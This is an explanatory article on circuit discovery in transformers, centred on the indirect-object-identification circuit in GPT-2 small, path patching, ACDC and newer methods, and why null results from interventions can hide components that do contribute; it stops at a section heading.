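# Incomplete circuit discovery in transformers and the interpretation of null results

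## Attention heads, circuits and interventions

Circuit discovery is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Researchers pick one narrow behaviour of a language model and search for a circuit, a small set of the model's components and connections that produces the behaviour. They search mainly by intervention, which means changing one component's output while the model runs and measuring how much the prediction changes. They add the component to the circuit if the prediction changes and usually leave it out otherwise, which can exclude components that do contribute. An unchanged prediction may mean that the component does nothing, but it may also mean that the component's effect is too small to notice, that another component compensates for the loss, or that the chosen prompts never exercise it.

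*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the source of the most studied circuit in a language model, set out to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Working backwards from the output, the researchers reached four attention heads and tested which earlier heads influence them through each of their three inputs, called queries, keys and values. They found influential heads for the values and the keys, and noted in parentheses that the queries had no significant direct effect. This null result shows that one kind of replacement, on one family of prompts, changed one score by less than the researchers counted as significant. The four heads may still rely on their queries, because swapping the queries would change nothing if they carried the same information on the original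 and replacement prompts.

These gaps matter because later work builds on the published circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses its groups of heads as the reference, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, treats the task as canonical.

### How a transformer scores the next word

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector that also encodes its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all previous layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

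Transformer layers come in two kinds. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and only heads carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones:

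$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\,(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The softmax turns the query-key products into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the result back into the residual stream. (The formula omits a scaling constant and the normalisation of the inputs.) The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. An earlier head can influence a later head's queries, keys or values, because the later head computes all three from the residual stream, which includes the earlier head's output.

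After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from components, apart from the normalisation, so it makes sense to ask how much a single head adds to the logit for "Mary".

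### Circuits as subgraphs

One can draw this computation as a graph whose nodes are components, with an arrow from one node to another when the output of the first is a direct input to the second. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The researcher chooses what counts as a node, which may be a whole layer, a head, a single neuron, or one head's query at one position. In their 2022 study, a node was a head at a particular token position, and the final circuit had 26 heads and covered 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

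To run a circuit by itself, researchers disable every node outside it and read the logits. They call the circuit faithful if it then behaves like the full model, and complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a looser working definition, a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they accept that the result depends on the method. Their repeated searches on the same task found circuits with different connections that did the same job. So a connection's absence from one published circuit is weak evidence that the model never uses it.

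### The indirect object task

The task in the 2022 study is indirect object identification, or IOI. Each prompt names two people, repeats one name as the subject of the main clause, and stops just before the other name would appear again. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names from a list of 100.

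Every description of the circuit refers to four positions in the prompt. In the example above, IO is the indirect object, "Mary", S1 is the first "John", and S2 is the second "John". END is the last token, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

The main score is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The model ranked the correct name above the subject's name 99.3% of the time, but gave the correct name an average probability of only 49% because other continuations were also possible.

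In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference between two names to other metrics. It is close to linear in the residual stream, so the contributions of separate components roughly add up. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's also cancels anything that raises both equally. This helps when studying how the model chooses between the names, but a component that makes the model expect some name without favouring either will score zero.

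### Ablation and the choice of replacement

Ablating a component, or knocking it out, means replacing its output during a run with another value to remove the information the output carries.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average output as a kind of constant offset, and zero is an arbitrary departure from it. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the mean and resample methods keep the model closer to its normal range of activity, but delete only information that varies across the reference prompts and leave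 constant information in place.

In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated heads using averages over prompts with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", instead of averages over IOI prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so if a head's output signals that some name occurs twice, the average over IOI prompts also contains that signal, and ablating with it would leave the signal intact. The average over three-name prompts lacks the signal. They also averaged within each template, which kept the grammatical role of each position fixed and so preserved what the heads encode about grammar.

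The choice of replacement value can determine whether a connection counts as part of the circuit at all. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its mechanism was known in advance. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. The model uses only token positions from one of its connections. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation of that connection has no effect, while zero ablation destroys the information. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if a researcher wants the circuit to include the decision that a name should come next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that decision as given.

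### Activation patching, noising and denoising

Activation patching is the more controlled form of this experiment. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in a chosen respect, a clean one that shows the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not, and runs the model three times:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations, that is, the outputs of the components.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save its activations too.
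3. Run one of the two prompts again with a single component's activation taken from the other run, let the rest of the model compute as usual, and record the change in the score.

The meaning of "activation patching" varies between papers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses "interchange intervention" for swapping in activations from another input, and notes that some papers count ablations as activation patching too.

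Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run. If inserting a head's output from the Alice, Bob and Charlie prompt shrinks the lead of "Mary" over "John", the head's normal output was needed for the full lead. Denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run. If inserting a head's output from the Mary and John prompt makes the model favour "Mary" in the corrupted run, that output was enough to restore the answer.

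Noising (corrupting a component) and denoising (restoring one) can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with components A and B feeding a third, C. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing, so denoising misses both. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either one recovers the behaviour, but corrupting only one does nothing, so noising misses both.

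Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the noising version as a formula for the contribution of a component $n$:

$$c(n) = \Big|\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, L\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{noise}})))\big) - L\big(M(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \,\big] \Big|$$

Here $M$ gives the model's logits, $L$ turns them into a score such as the logit difference, and "do" marks the swap of the component's activation for its value on the corrupted prompt. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompt pairs. This definition averages before taking the absolute value, so a component that raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has a contribution of zero.

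### Direct and total effects

Swapping an activation can affect the output by many routes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates them using definitions from causal inference. The total effect of a swap is the change in the output when everything downstream can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component stays at its original value, so that only the direct route to the output remains.

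A head at END that copies "Mary" into the residual stream has a large direct effect on the logits. A head that acts at S2 has a direct effect of exactly zero on the prediction at END, because only a later head can move its output to another position. Its total effect may still be large. A head's total effect can also be small when its direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

Wang and colleagues use "direct effect" a little more broadly in the IOI study. They held the other attention heads fixed but let the MLP layers recompute, so the effect includes routes that pass through MLPs.

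### Null results and false negatives

A null result is a measurement in which an intervention has no detectable effect. A false negative is a component that the search fails to report even though it contributes to the behaviour. Null results turn into false negatives when researchers treat "no effect exists", "no effect was detected" and "no effect was looked for" as the same finding.

Some interventions can have no effect because of the architecture. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so changing a head's output at END cannot alter the computation at the earlier S2 position on any prompt. Other interventions have exactly zero effect only for a particular pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". A component that only registers that the answer is a country should behave the same on both prompts.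 If its activation is identical, patching it from one prompt to the other changes nothing, even though the model may need that component to answer correctly.

More often, researchers have run a test and detected nothing, which leaves open an effect too small for the test to detect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore uses the term "bounded absence", meaning that any effect is smaller than some stated size. Bayat Makou and colleagues report a similar kind of negative result. They found no reliable evidence that circuits extracted from prompts with rare tokens compute something different from circuits extracted from prompts with common ones. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. The same procedure did distinguish between two separate mechanisms in small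 transformers that they had trained to use both.

A test may lack the power to find anything. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how strongly certain directions in a model's activations overlap with a subspace for moral content. At one position, directions that should have overlapped scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the upper range of random directions reached 0.557, so a low score there could not show that anything was absent. The IOI remark about queries is also a report of no detected effect, with no number or threshold, so a reader cannot tell how small an effect it rules out.

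Finally, some components go untested. Wang and colleagues traced what feeds the queries of the heads that copy the name, but not what feeds their values or keys. They reasoned that the values seemed to copy the input tokens and that the keys at such an early position probably held little information about the task. They also left MLP layers out of the search. In preliminary checks, the model still did well when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the layers after the first together.

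## Tracing a circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by starting at the logits and working backwards. They looked first for heads that act on the logits directly, then for heads that act on those heads, and so on towards the input. Each step requires measuring how one component influences another with the other routes between them blocked. Ordinary activation patching does not provide this measurement, so they designed path patching.

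### Path patching

Path patching needs two prompts, a sender and a receiver. In the IOI study the original prompt is an IOI sentence, and the new prompt is its three-name counterpart. The sender is an attention head. The receiver is either one input (query, key or value) of one or more later heads, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Wang and colleagues define the procedure as four runs of the model:

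1. Run the new prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again. Hold every attention head at its stored output from run 2, except the sender, which gets its output from run 1. Recompute the MLP layers and the layer norms (the normalisation steps). Record the value the receiver would take under these conditions.
4. Run the original prompt a last time without freezing any heads. Insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified model.

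They averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The freezing in run 3 isolates the route from sender to receiver. Suppose the sender is head 7.9, meaning head 9 in layer 7 with both numbers counted from zero, and the receiver is the query of head 9.9. A change in 7.9 could alter 8.6, which could then alter the query of 9.9. Freezing 8.6 blocks that route, so the change can reach the query only directly through the residual stream or through the MLP layers in between. In run 4, the altered query can affect the output of 9.9, any later component that reads that output, and finally the logits.

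A path-patching score therefore excludes any influence that passes through an intermediate head. A sender that affects the receiver only through such a head scores zero, and the search can find it only after the intermediate head becomes the receiver. The score does include influence that passes through MLP layers, so a link between two heads in the published circuit may depend on an MLP layer that the circuit does not show.

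### The search for the IOI circuit

The search began by patching the path from each head at END to the logits, and only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads push the output towards the correct name. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the difference, so these two push the output away from it. Wang and colleagues kept all five heads.

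Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the researchers tested the heads' functions separately. The three positive heads attended to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. When the researchers fed each of these heads an early representation of a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. The two opposing heads, which they called negative name movers, passed the same test when the sign of their output was reversed.

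Wang and colleagues next tried to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They traced only the name movers' queries, setting aside the keys and values for the reasons given earlier. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a significant effect through the queries. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so the researchers named them S-inhibition heads.

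These four heads could be steering attention away from the name "John" or away from the place where it first occurred. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues built prompts that reversed the position signal, or randomised or reversed the name signal, and patched in the four heads' outputs from those prompts. A simple sum fitted the results with a mean error of 7% of the normal score:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

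Each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The position signal thus has more than twice the weight of the name signal.

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to S2, so they must get the position of S1 from other heads. Path patching into their values at S2 identified four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which the researchers called duplicate-token heads, attend from S2 back to S1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token just after S1, which is typical of the induction heads known from earlier work. Path patching into the keys added 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have similar but more diffuse attention patterns. Patching into the queries gave a null result, so the researchers did not search further along that route.

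An induction head usually depends on a previous-token head. In a sequence A B … A, the previous-token head writes at B that the preceding token was A, and the induction head at the second A uses this information to find B. Wang and colleagues therefore patched into the induction heads' keys at the token after S1 and found two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. They also tested the induction heads' queries and found no significant effect. They report no path patching further back, into the inputs of the duplicate-token or previous-token heads, although 3.0 and 4.11 both have several layers of heads before them.

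Finally, they knocked out the three name movers together to check whether they had missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the first step in the damaged model and found heads that had taken over the role. They kept eight of these as backup name movers, using a 2% cutoff that they describe as arbitrary.

| Class | Heads | Route on which the search found them |
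|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | To the logits, raising the score |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | To the logits, lowering the score |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | To the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | To the S-inhibition heads' values (0.10: keys) |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | To the S-inhibition heads' values (5.8, 5.9: keys) |
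| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | To the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | To the logits, after removal of the name movers |

This gives 26 heads in seven classes. Experiments support each link in the chain, but the chain can still leave out much of what the heads do. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from single sender-receiver links to any set of paths, so that researchers could measure how much a proposed explanation leaves out. They list the paths that supposedly matter, give all the others activations from a different text, and record how much the model's loss changes.

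They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the simplest account, an induction head reads its query and value directly from the tokens and its key from a previous-token head. This account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect, where 0% means doing no better than assuming the heads do nothing. Adding routes that carry information about the same tokens through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%. Researchers can therefore correctly identify the main route and still miss most of the effect. Both percentages cover everything the induction heads do on ordinary web text, so they do not estimate the gaps in the IOI circuit.

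### Automating the search with ACDC

The manual search took many rounds of experiments and judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching part with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph of the model and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it tries removing each incoming connection, or edge, by replacing what the edge carries with the activation from a corrupted prompt. With $G$ for the full model and $H$ for the graph that remains so far, ACDC deletes the edge from $w$ to $v$ if

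$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H\big) < \tau$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reduced graph's predictions are from the full model's. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC tests each edge in the graph left by its earlier deletions and never restores a deleted edge, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC deletes the first head it tests, because the second can still produce the output, and then keeps the second because no other head can. The resulting circuit works but omits one of the two heads that contribute to the output in the full model.

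On IOI, the main ACDC run took eight minutes on one GPU and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. The nine were sufficient to do the task, but the run missed the other 17, including both negative name movers. The ACDC paper is inconsistent about whether the nine include previous-token heads. With the threshold about 14 times lower, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges and recovered negative name movers and previous-token heads. It also returned heads that the manual study had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11, which may be false positives or heads that the manual search missed.

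When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the score instead of the KL divergence, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. Those heads lower the logit difference, so deleting them looks like an improvement when the aim is to keep it high.

The results on other tasks were also mixed. One hand-found circuit makes GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC recovered all five types of component in this circuit but only 68 of the 262 edges in its reference version, and it selected no edges from outside the circuit. On a task that involved completing Python documentation, ACDC missed a supporting head at the chosen threshold but found another that the human researchers had added only later, to improve performance. Conmy and colleagues caution that the reference circuits probably omit important edges, which limits what agreement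 with them can prove.

### Learning which parts to keep

Mask-learning methods replace the sequence of separate tests with one optimisation. Each component or edge $i$ gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1. At 1 it carries its normal activation, at 0 it carries the corrupted one, and in between it carries a mixture. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to minimise an objective of the form

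$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H_m\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

Here $H_m$ is the masked model. The first term penalises changes in its predictions, and the second penalises every part that stays in. After training, the researcher rounds the numbers to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an early version, Subnetwork Probing, for comparison with ACDC.

The mask covers all parts at once, so it can in principle detect when two of them matter only in combination. But if either of two heads is enough, keeping both increases the size penalty without improving performance on the chosen prompts. In the toy model with two interchangeable heads, Subnetwork Probing also found only one.

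*IBCircuit* (2026) describes a newer mask method that needs no corrupted prompts. It limits the information that passes through the mask while requiring the masked model to keep performing the task. It selected edges on IOI better than the methods it was compared with, but had difficulty reaching the best faithfulness when the circuit had to be extremely small.

### Discovery methods in 2025 and 2026

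ACDC needs one run of the model for each edge it tests, which takes a lot of compute in large models. Current work relies mostly on gradient estimates. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, software that includes thirteen discovery algorithms, including ACDC. They recommend EAP-IG as the default, a form of attribution patching that estimates the effect of every edge from gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

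The main standard for comparing methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built from four tasks and four language models, including IOI and GPT-2 small. A method ranks the edges, and the benchmark extracts circuits of increasing size from the ranking, starting at 0.1% of the edges. For each circuit $C$ in a model $N$, it computes the faithfulness

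$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The benchmark then combines the sizes into two scores. CPR (the circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of $f$, so higher is better. CMD (the circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

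EAP-IG had the best average results on both scores. UGS, a mask-learning method, came close on CMD but needed too much memory for the larger models. Exact patching of every edge did not always work best, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. On IOI, its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. EAP-IG scored 0.02 in Qwen-2.5, and a random ranking scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is slow. They also note that exact patching tests each edge separately, so its results may not predict what happens when many edges are missing at once.

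*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. One team averaged several gradient scores with a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's values. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so these circuits favour the correct name far more strongly than the model does. A search can achieve this by leaving out components that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers. A circuit can therefore have a high CPR despite large omissions, whereas CMD penalises circuits for exceeding the model's preference for the correct name.

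Another team improved its CMD scores by repeatedly resampling the training prompts and discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign. This makes the circuit more stable, but it can remove an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

ACDC remains useful where small circuits matter more than speed. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compared it with EAP-IG and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning to prune edges. On IOI, ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.90 with 211 edges after 11,918 runs of the model. EAP-IG needed at least 1,000 edges to reach a similar level, but once the edges were scored, selecting them required no further runs. The learned policy reached 0.96 with 1,123 edges after 2,528 runs.

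The newest methods try to score sets of components instead of single ones. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which repeatedly draws a set of heads, patches them all at once, and makes sets with larger effects more likely in later draws. It can also hold some downstream heads at their normal values so that they cannot compensate. In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 when scored alone, and the name movers only 0.14. Holding downstream heads fixed reversed this misleading ranking, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Freezing heads in path patching serves the same purpose, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues found the name movers first.

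On the benchmark's public test set, one untuned run of JuntaLearner had a better CMD than the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, a recent competitor. Removing JuntaLearner's circuits also reduced task performance more than removing Matryoshka Attribution's.

None of these methods establishes which heads belong in the IOI circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which each combination of corruption method and score recovered a different subset of the IOI heads, and none recovered them all. Better scores may not solve this. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size produced by the same discovery method, and finds cases in which the circuit with higher faithfulness is worse.

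### Errors inherited along the search

A backward search tests only components upstream of those it has already found, so if it misses one component, it also misses every component that acts only through that one. The previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, affect the IOI answer through the induction heads, which act through the S-inhibition heads, which act through the name movers. Path patching blocks routes through intermediate heads, so the earlier steps could not measure this influence. If Wang and colleagues had missed the induction heads, they would have had no reason to run the test that revealed the previous-token heads.

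Wang and colleagues traced the inputs of the three name movers, but they report no similar search for the two negative name movers or the eight backups. A head that influences the answer only through one of those ten heads would be missing from the circuit, however strong its effect.

In ACDC the same problem follows from the deletion rule. Once the algorithm has removed every edge leaving a node, that node can no longer affect the output. Removing an edge that enters it changes the KL divergence by exactly zero, which is below any positive threshold, so ACDC removes those edges too. In the nine-head IOI run, losing the negative name movers guaranteed a null result for every connection into them, regardless of whether that connection matters in the intact model.

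When a method works in stages, errors in an early stage can carry over to later ones even if the method doesn't search backwards. Khadka's policy cannot search all of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, so EAP-IG first reduces them to 3,000. No later step can recover an edge that this filter discards. For induction, the filter would have had to keep about 16,000 edges to include a faithful circuit, and Khadka left induction out of the study.

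Researchers can also measure each head's total effect in the intact model, a check that does not depend on the order in which heads are discovered. If a head has a large total effect but is absent from the circuit, this suggests a missing link, even if nobody has found the heads it acts through. The check fails when compensation or cancellation keeps the total effect small.

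## Testing whether a head acts through queries, keys or values

A backward search traces one input of a head at a time, so the researcher has to decide which inputs to test. A test of a head's queries cannot reveal an earlier head that influences the later one only through its keys. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues found heads acting through some of these inputs and nothing significant through others. They left a few inputs untested because they expected to find little.

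### Query, key and value composition

An earlier head can influence a later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these influences query, key and value composition.

Query and key composition change where a later head attends, while value composition changes what it copies. Suppose one head copies information from position 3 to position 7, and a later head copies from 7 to 12. If the later head's values include what the earlier head wrote, the pair moves information from 3 to 12 and behaves like one extra head with its own attention pattern. Query and key composition do not act like a single extra head in this way.

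A little algebra separates the two routes that affect attention. Write the residual stream at position $i$ as $r_i + o_i$, where $o_i$ is the output of one earlier head and $r_i$ is everything else. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the later head's score from position $i$ to position $j$, before the softmax, is

$$(r_i + o_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(r_j + o_j) = r_i^\top W_{QK} r_j + o_i^\top W_{QK} r_j + r_i^\top W_{QK} o_j + o_i^\top W_{QK} o_j$$

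The term $o_i^\top W_{QK} r_j$ is the earlier head's influence through the query, and $r_i^\top W_{QK} o_j$ is its influence through the key. The term $o_i^\top W_{QK} o_j$ depends on both the query and the key, and is zero if either output is missing.

Induction heads can work through either queries or keys. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan", so it continues the text with "athan". In the key-based version, a previous-token head has written at "athan" that the preceding token was "N", and the induction head's query at the second "N" matches this information.

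*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a query-based version of induction in GPT-2. An earlier head at the second "N" attends to the first "N" and copies its position embedding, the vector that encodes a token's position. The induction head's query shifts this position forward by one to match "athan". This requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has and the other models in the study lacked. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two versions in two-layer models, where a duplicate-token head supplies the position for the query.

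Both versions make the induction head attend to the same token, so its attention pattern alone does not show which one the model uses. The IOI circuit has previous-token heads and duplicate-token heads in earlier layers than its induction heads, so either version is possible there.

### Patching one input of one head

A head that writes at position $i$ uses only the query from position $i$, but it uses keys and values from every position up to $i$. Patching a query therefore requires choosing only the position where the head writes, while patching a key or value also requires choosing a source position.

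Let a tilde mark a vector from the other prompt. The three patches on one head are:

- Query: compute the scores $\tilde q_i \cdot k_j$ for all $j$, apply the softmax, and average the clean values with the new weights.
- Key at position $p$: replace only the score $q_i \cdot k_p$ with $q_i \cdot \tilde k_p$, apply the softmax, and average the clean values.
- Value at position $p$: keep the clean attention weights and add $W_O A_{ip}(\tilde v_p - v_p)$ to the head's output.

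A key patch at one position also changes the attention to every other position, because the softmax weights must sum to one.

Swapping a head's whole query tests whether the query matters at all. Path patching tests how one particular earlier head contributes to that query, by inserting the query the later head would have computed if the earlier head's output had been different. The two tests can give different results. If two earlier heads push the query in opposite directions, swapping the whole query may change little even though patching either path alone has an effect.

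### What the IOI study tested

| Receiving heads | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Tested: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Not tested, on the argument that they hold little about the task | Not tested, on the argument that they copy the token |
| S-inhibition heads | Tested: nothing significant | Tested: 0.10, 5.8, 5.9, with 0.1 and 3.0 acting in the opposite direction | Tested: 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
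| Induction heads | Tested: nothing significant | Tested: 2.2, 4.11 | No test reported |

The table contains two measured null results, one for the queries of the S-inhibition heads and one for the queries of the induction heads. The two gaps for the name movers are assumptions.

#### Name movers

The assumption about keys is partly safe because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The key at "Mary" therefore cannot encode that "John" occurs twice, and neither can the key at the first "John". The key at the second "John" could, because the duplicate-token and induction heads write there, and Wang and colleagues give no argument about the keys at that position.

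Their results for the queries also suggest that the keys do not need to mark the right answer. When they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with ones in which the name and position signals were both reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, reversing the model's choice. The S-inhibition heads act at END, so this replacement changed the name movers' queries but not the keys at the names.

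The keys must still contain something for the query to match. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for the source of this content using a method that needs no corrupted prompts. They found that heads very early in the model do contribute to the name movers' keys at the indirect object. For name mover 9.9, the strength of the relevant signal in a token's residual stream cleanly separated names from other words.

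This fits the claim that the keys contain little task-specific information, since being a name does not distinguish "Mary" from "John". But the 26-head circuit includes no heads that act at the position of "Mary", so it leaves out the heads that supply this signal. Path patching with three-name prompts would probably have missed them anyway, because those prompts also have a name at that position.

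The evidence for the assumption about values is the copying test, which used each name's representation after the first MLP layer. That early representation is enough for copying, but the test does not measure what heads in layers 1 to 8 add to the name movers' values.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits the matrices of attention heads into separate directions and finds several overlapping functions within name movers, so these heads may do more than copy. It does not trace which earlier heads contribute to the values.

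#### S-inhibition heads

The values at S2 had the largest effect, and they mainly carry position. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from prompts that had a different position signal. The drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

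The S-inhibition heads also pass on the subject's name, so they must get it from somewhere else. They may read it directly from the token at S2. A search that uses only attention heads as senders would miss that route, which involves no earlier head.

Patching the keys at S2 had smaller effects and added three heads to the circuit, which Wang and colleagues suggest amplify the position signal. The two duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, help the model answer correctly through the values but hurt it through the keys. Patching the whole output of either head measures the net of these opposing effects, so it understates the head's effect through each route.

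The null result for the queries does not explain why the S-inhibition heads at END attend to S2, with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues list these attention patterns among the things they do not understand. Perhaps no earlier head shapes the query, and the token "to", its position and the MLP layers are enough to produce it. Or earlier heads may write something into the query that is the same on both prompts. For instance, a query that matches the subject of the last clause would work equally well on "John gave a drink to" and "Charlie gave a drink to".

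#### Induction heads

The two heads found through the keys at S1+1 (the token after the first "John") are also the two heads in GPT-2 small that attend most strongly to the previous token on random text, which supports the key-based account.

Wang and colleagues knew of the query-based mechanism when they tested the queries at S2. Their null result is more informative than the one for the S-inhibition heads, because the three-name prompt has no earlier copy of the name for a duplicate-token head to point to. The patch should therefore remove any pointer from the query.

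Even so, the patch left the key-based mechanism intact, and that may have been enough to keep the induction heads attending to S1+1. The duplicate-token heads could also send the position of S1 directly to the S-inhibition heads. The result therefore indicates that the model does not need the query route when these other routes work, but the query route may still contribute some attention of its own.

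The induction heads' values remain unexplained. In ordinary text these heads copy the token they attend to, but in the IOI circuit their output serves as a position signal. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads produce this signal.

### Why a route in use can show no effect

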